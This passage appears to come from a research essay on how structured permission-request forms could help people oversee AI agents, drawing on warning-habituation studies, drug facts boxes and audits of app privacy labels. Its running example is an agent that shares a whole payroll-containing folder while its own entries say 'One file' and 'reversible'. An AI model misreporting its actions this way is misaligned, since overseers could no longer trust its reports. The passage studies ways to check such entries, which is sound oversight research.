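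Text outside a standard dialog can also change how people read it. Chromium describes websites that tell visitors to click "allow" to prove they aren't a robot just before the browser shows its own permission prompt. The site can't change the prompt's wording, which is accurate, but it has already given the visitor a false explanation of what "allow" means. Agents can influence how people read a request without intending to, because most requests follow a conversation in which the agent has explained its plan. An experiment that replaced the prose in the request with structured fields but kept the agent's earlier messages would test the fields on people who had already seen a free-text explanation.

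Chromium's guidance also reports that people often make rational decisions about notifications, location, cameras and microphones, because they can tell what they get in return and how a site might abuse the access. They do worse with technical capabilities whose risks have little to do with their apparent purpose. Chromium gives no figures for these claims. If they are right, an external recipient field should be among the easier fields to use, since most people understand what it means for a stranger to receive a document.

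### The same form, many times

Habituation could weaken even a well-designed form. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a consent dialog shown to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more likely users were to consent. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of such agreements had trained people to accept them without thinking.

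Structured disclosures could have the same problem, because people would also come to recognise them at a glance. Even if the form makes risks easy to find, people might click the button without reading the entries, including computed ones.

Some researchers have tried to hold people's attention by varying a warning's appearance. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans to compare ordinary security warnings with polymorphic ones, which look different each time they appear. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second showing of an ordinary warning but fell less with polymorphic warnings. Brain scans measure how much people process an image, not whether they make good decisions.

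Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) also measured behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. For three weeks, participants installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for warnings whose design kept changing. In a companion study that used brain scans and eye tracking over a working week, attention to the warnings partly recovered between days.

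These results are evidence against a form that always looks identical. But shuffling the fields would make an unusual entry harder to spot. As a compromise, the form could keep the fields in the same order and change only the emphasis, for example by enlarging a computed value that differs from those in the user's recent requests. This would vary the form's appearance and also show the user which value is unusual.

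People do not always stop heeding a warning after seeing it repeatedly. The rate at which users heeded Chrome's redesigned SSL warning stayed almost level for months after its release, which Felt and colleagues take as evidence that novelty alone did not cause the improvement. But most of their users saw no more than one SSL warning a month. Someone closely supervising an agent can face dozens of requests in a day, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts.

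### From browsers to agents

The difference in frequency means browser data probably overstates how much attention people pay to routine requests from agents. It may be a better guide where automatic review handles most actions and a person sees only a few requests a month. Even then, refusing a request may stop work the person wanted done, whereas someone who turns back from a suspicious website can often go elsewhere.

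A more important difference is who writes the message. A website can't edit the browser's warning, and a bank's confirmation message reports the transfer the bank received, but the agent in the accountant example described its own action. Evidence from warnings therefore applies most directly to computed values, where the main danger is that people won't read or compare a correct entry.

For declared values, the closest parallel among these studies is the one in which bank customers checked a transfer against a false confirmation page. Those customers had an invoice on the desk with the right account number, but a reviewer asked to approve a folder share may have no similar reference to check.

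## Evidence from product and privacy labels

Product labels are much like structured disclosures in that they give the same few facts in the same place for every item. Some researchers have tested whether labels help people choose well, and others have checked whether the entries are true. An agent's disclosures would need to be both helpful and accurate, because a form that is easy to understand also conveys the agent's mistakes more effectively.

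### Drug facts boxes

The drug facts box is a one-page table of a drug's benefits and side effects, showing what happened to people in clinical trials who took the drug and to those who didn't. Its designers, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, tested it in two randomized trials published in 2009. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, reports that 109 people in one trial saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with a box for each drug, while 122 saw the advertisements with the standard list of risks and side effects. The drug names were invented but the data were real, and one drug was clearly better. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, the other trial gave 219 people advertisements for two heart drugs, and participants in both trials answered by mail.

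Wiencke and HealthDay News give these results:

| What participants got right | With facts boxes | With standard advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| One heartburn drug was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Which heartburn drug to choose | 68% | 31% |
| The two heartburn drugs had similar side effects | About 80% | 38% |
| How much one heart drug reduced the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

These gaps don't show that a table works better than prose, because the boxes also gave figures for how well the drugs worked, which the standard advertisements left out.

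*Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) compared a table with ordinary prose containing the same facts. The 2,305 UK participants read about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults, then answered 12 questions with the summary still on the screen. Participants who read the table got 79.6% of answers right, compared with 69.7% for those who read prose, and they did better at every level of education. About six weeks later, when participants answered from memory, the gap was two percentage points.

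The layout made no difference to how much people trusted the information (about 3.6 out of 5 in both groups), how informed they felt, or how many would recommend the treatment (63% with the table and 61% with prose). Neither treatment was clearly the right choice, so the unchanged decisions aren't a failure. It would be a failure if reviewers understood a harmful permission request better and still approved it. The trust result is further evidence that a tidy layout isn't persuasive by itself, although every entry in these tables was accurate.

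People can misread a correct figure. Of the 1,519 participants who left comments, 7.9% wrote about the sample size, and many objected that 100 or 1,000 patients were too few, mistaking the "out of 100" in a rate for the size of the study. "214 files" is hard to misread this way, but a reviewer could easily misunderstand a risk score such as 0.19 shown on its own.

### Privacy policies and connected devices

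Privacy labels are modeled on food nutrition labels. Patrick Kelley and colleagues proposed them in 2009 as an alternative to long privacy policies, according to *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (2025).

Standardized formats don't always help. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested 749 people on several formats, including layered policies, which pair a short standardized summary with the full text. No format let people reliably understand a company's practices. People answered questions faster but less accurately with layered policies, perhaps because some never read past the summary. A permission request that puts its details behind a link is also layered.

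Researchers have also designed labels for connected devices such as cameras and thermostats. According to *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023), one group identified 47 factors that a label might cover. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues then asked 1,371 people how individual entries affected their sense of risk and their willingness to buy a device (*Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*). Participants generally saw more risk in the entries meant to signal it, such as one disclosing that the maker would sell the device's data. People reviewing an agent's request would probably understand a true entry about an external recipient just as well. However, the survey asked about single entries, so it doesn't show whether people would notice them while trying to finish a task.

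*Security Update Labels* (2019) describes earlier research that found security and privacy mattered to people buying a home camera or a smart thermostat, but not to people buying a smart toothbrush. Reviewers may likewise skip the risk fields in a permission request when the agent makes a risky action sound routine.

### Comparing two products

Labels seem to help most when people can compare products. Egelman, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy*, asked 483 US residents which of four similar apps they would be most willing to buy. The cheapest ($0.49) requested access to the internet, the phone's location and its microphone, while the most expensive ($1.99) requested only internet access. With the four apps side by side, 120 people (25%) chose the most expensive and 212 (44%) the cheapest.

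In a second experiment, 353 Android users each saw a single app with one of five sets of permissions and said how much they would want to be paid to try it. They asked for more if the app requested access to their contacts, but access to their location or photos made no clear difference. The permissions also had no effect on the price people thought the app should sell for. Participants answered different questions in the two experiments, so the contrast can't be attributed entirely to the side-by-side display. Egelman and colleagues call their results upper bounds because nobody spent any money.

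Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013), in *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, asked people to choose between two apps in each of six categories, where one app requested fewer permissions than the other. Some of the 366 online participants saw a "Privacy Facts" checklist on each app's page, just before the reviews. Others saw Android's permissions list, either on the app's page or on the usual separate screen after the download button. The table gives the share of people who chose the app with fewer permissions.

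| Category | Privacy Facts checklist | Permissions on the app's page | Usual permissions screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 61% | 50% | 41% |
| Calorie tracking | 73% | 73% | 56% |
| Twitter app | 53% | 35% | 25% |
| Document scanning | 60% | 63% | 73% |
| Music streaming | 29% | 23% | 18% |
| Flight tracking | 35% | 37% | 41% |

Compared with the usual screen, the checklist raised the share of people choosing the app that requested fewer permissions in four categories and lowered it in two. If each display had about 122 viewers, differences of less than roughly 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. By that standard, only the Twitter result shows that the checklist's wording and layout helped beyond its earlier position on the page. In the music and flight categories, where the apps also differed in brand or star rating, most people chose the app that requested more permissions,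 whichever display they saw.

People rarely compared apps' permissions unless the display made it easy. In a laboratory session, Kelley and colleagues found that 20 participants spent an average of 3.2 seconds on the usual permissions screen. Four never looked at it, and only one compared the permissions of two apps, in a single category.

### What a permission request can be compared with

A permission request usually concerns one action, and the reviewer can only accept or refuse it. Someone who sees "214 files" has to decide from memory whether that is a lot for the task. The form's four fields also list only risks and leave out the action's benefit, which is progress on the task. Woloshin told HealthDay News that people can't make sense of side effects without knowing the benefit, and *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review he co-authored, recommends showing the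 two together.

Software could supply a comparison by asking the agent for a second way to do the task. This invented table shows computed values for two ways of getting the summary to the accountant:

| Field | Share the folder | Email one document |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Access can be withdrawn; downloaded copies cannot be recalled | The message cannot be recalled |
| Blast radius | 214 files, plus any added later | 1 file |
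| Data touched | Passes on payroll records (12 files) and other business files; 9 scanned files unknown | Passes on summary totals |
| External recipient | The accountant's address | The accountant's address |

The owner could see at once that emailing one document discloses far less. With the agent's own entries, however, both columns would read "One file" and "Summary totals", and sharing the folder would look slightly better because the agent had rated it as reversible. A comparison therefore helps with a mistaken assessment only if software computes at least some of the entries. Comparisons also take longer to read, and many routine actions, such as running a set of tests, have no alternative worth listing.

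### Audits of labels that developers write themselves

Apple added privacy labels to its App Store in 2020, and Google added a similar Data safety section to its store in 2022. App developers use both to declare what data their apps collect. These labels are the closest precedent for an agent's declared values.

*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent audit of whether apps' disclosures match the data they send. The researchers ran 324 apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset for up to 20 minutes each, using custom hardware to operate the headset, and recorded the network traffic. At least one data flow was undisclosed or wrongly described in 188 apps, which is 58.0% of all the apps and 76% of the 247 that sent any traffic. The figure covers disclosures in the privacy policy, the App Store label, and the manifest, which is a machine-readable file.

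Labels had 1,785 violations, the most of the three. In 1,127 cases the label omitted a type of data that the app sent, and in the other 658, which came from 64 apps, it stated that the app did not collect the data. Short tests can miss data that an app sends only occasionally, so the true totals are probably higher. Apple reproduced the findings after Xiong and colleagues reported them.

The manifests are the nearest equivalent to yes-or-no fields such as MCP's annotations. Of the 84 apps with a manifest, 41 had errors in it. In 23 of these, the developer set the tracking field to "false" although the app sent data to known tracking services. Apple uses manifests to automate part of its review, so a false entry can mislead software as well as people, just as a false read-only annotation can.

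An audit can also compare one declaration with another. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) compared the privacy policies and Google labels of 2,047 Spanish-language apps and found that developers tended to list more types of data in the policy than in the label. This comparison can't establish which document is right. Some earlier studies went further. One, described in *PrivPRISM* (2026), examined nearly 5,000 Android apps and found that 81% misrepresented their data practices in the Data safety section. That figure isn't directly comparable with Xiong and colleagues' 58.0%, because the platforms and methods differ and a single wrong item can be enough to count an app as inaccurate.

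### Why honest developers get labels wrong

Many errors arise because developers build apps partly from other companies' components, such as tools that measure how people use an app. Xiong and colleagues found that only 9.1% of the omissions from privacy policies involved data the developer collected directly, while the rest involved data collected by outside services. An agent is in a similar position when it calls a tool someone else wrote, and the entries in its disclosure may be least reliable for what the tool does after the call.

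Developers also have trouble with the labels' definitions. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) describes a study in which researchers watched and interviewed developers as they completed Apple's labels. The developers often misunderstood the terms or were unsure what they had to disclose. *PrivPRISM* reports that developers also struggled with Google's abstract definitions and had no automated tools to identify data collected through the phone's own system functions.

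Xiong and colleagues contacted 119 developers and received ten replies. Four developers had relied on the component makers' descriptions, and five argued that their labels already covered the data. One had listed a device identifier under "Usage Data", although Apple's definitions require a separate entry for it. Another developer corrected their app's label. Ten replies are too few to show how many of the errors were honest mistakes, and developers whose labels are wrong have a reason to call the error a misunderstanding. The study that observed developers at work is better evidence that honest mistakes are common.

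These error rates don't transfer directly to agents. Developers can gain from a label that makes their app look less intrusive, whereas the accountant's agent had no comparable motive. An agent can also look inside the folder just before it fills in the form. But an agent writes its entries in seconds, while a developer can take days over one label and correct it later for future users. Correcting an agent's entry is too late once the accountant has downloaded the payroll files.

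*Disclosure Divergence* reports that an earlier study of Google's Data safety section found both under-reporting and over-reporting. Over-reporting in an agent's disclosure fields would add to the false alarms that reviewers learn to ignore.

### Assumptions that go beyond the label

A favorable entry on a label may lead people to assume that the product's other qualities are favorable too, an effect food researchers call a health halo. In a permission request, "External recipient: none" might make a reviewer less likely to consider whether the action can be undone. The label trials described here provide almost no direct evidence on this.

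The nearest parallel is the label "privacy policy". *Persistent Misperceptions* (2018) reports the "misplaced confidence most Americans have" in that label, although a privacy policy can permit a company to share data. A risk form could reassure reviewers in the same way, whatever its entries. Researchers could show reviewers a request with one reassuring entry and the other three missing, then ask what they assume about the missing ones. *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* describes a 180-person study of device labels with a related design, which showed five security and privacy factors both separately and together.

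There is little evidence on whether people discount labels that they know to be self-declared. One hint comes from Brick and colleagues' study, in which the survey company accidentally left out the line giving the sources of the medical evidence. Only 3.2% of the people who commented mentioned that it was missing, though comments were optional, so others may have noticed without saying so. In Kelley and colleagues' research, some participants weren't worried about apps sharing their data because they believed that Android or Google was protecting them. When asked, participants also made up reasons why an app might need a permission. A reviewer might similarly invent a reason for an odd entry in an agent's request.

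None of this shows whether a note such as "agent's estimate" beside an entry would make people more skeptical of it.

### Ways of keeping entries true

| Method | Use with product labels | Counterpart for an agent's fields |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Apple's published list of data types | A fixed set of permitted values, each with a definition |
| Testing | Recording what an app sends | Computing an entry before the action, or checking it against logs afterwards |
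| Generating entries from code | Software that drafts a privacy label | Computed values |
| Penalties | Regulators' action against deceptive claims | Only indirect, through the company that supplies the agent |
| Third-party certification | Ratings based on outside tests before sale | Certifying the software that computes the entries |

Definitions are the easiest to copy, but they can also hide information. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* notes that Google's label divides location only into precise and approximate, with the boundary at about three square kilometers. A location that an app infers in some other way can fall outside the label's scope, so a developer can fill in the label correctly without disclosing it. Similarly, a data field that covered only reads and writes would omit the folder share.

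Testing carries over best to agents' permission requests, and software can do it before any harm occurs. Xiong and colleagues' automatic method found 151 of the 157 violations they had found by hand in 50 apps, which suggests that automated checks can catch most of what a careful person would. After each approved action, software could also compare the agent's entries with logs of what it did. Over thousands of requests, this would show how often the agent gets each field wrong. The software could then stop accepting the agent's entries in fields it often gets wrong, and show "unknown" unless the software could compute the value itself. Logs are less useful for checking "can be undone", because nobody knows whether that entry was true until someone tries to undo the action.

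Penalties work mainly on people who lie or don't bother to check. A fine gives sincere people a reason to look harder, but it can't make them aware of a mistake. Since a model doesn't pay fines, the incentive would fall on the company that supplies it, which could respond by having software compute more of the disclosure entries.

Certification depends on the product staying the same after the test. *Security Update Labels* contrasts its proposal with a device label whose ratings require outside testing before sale. Similarly, Schwartz described the drug facts box as a summary of what the US drug regulator knows when it approves a drug. MCP's annotations could be checked the same way, but nobody can certify an agent's entries in advance because they are new for each request. An outside tester could instead run a file-counting program on hundreds of folders with known contents and publish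 how often it counted correctly.
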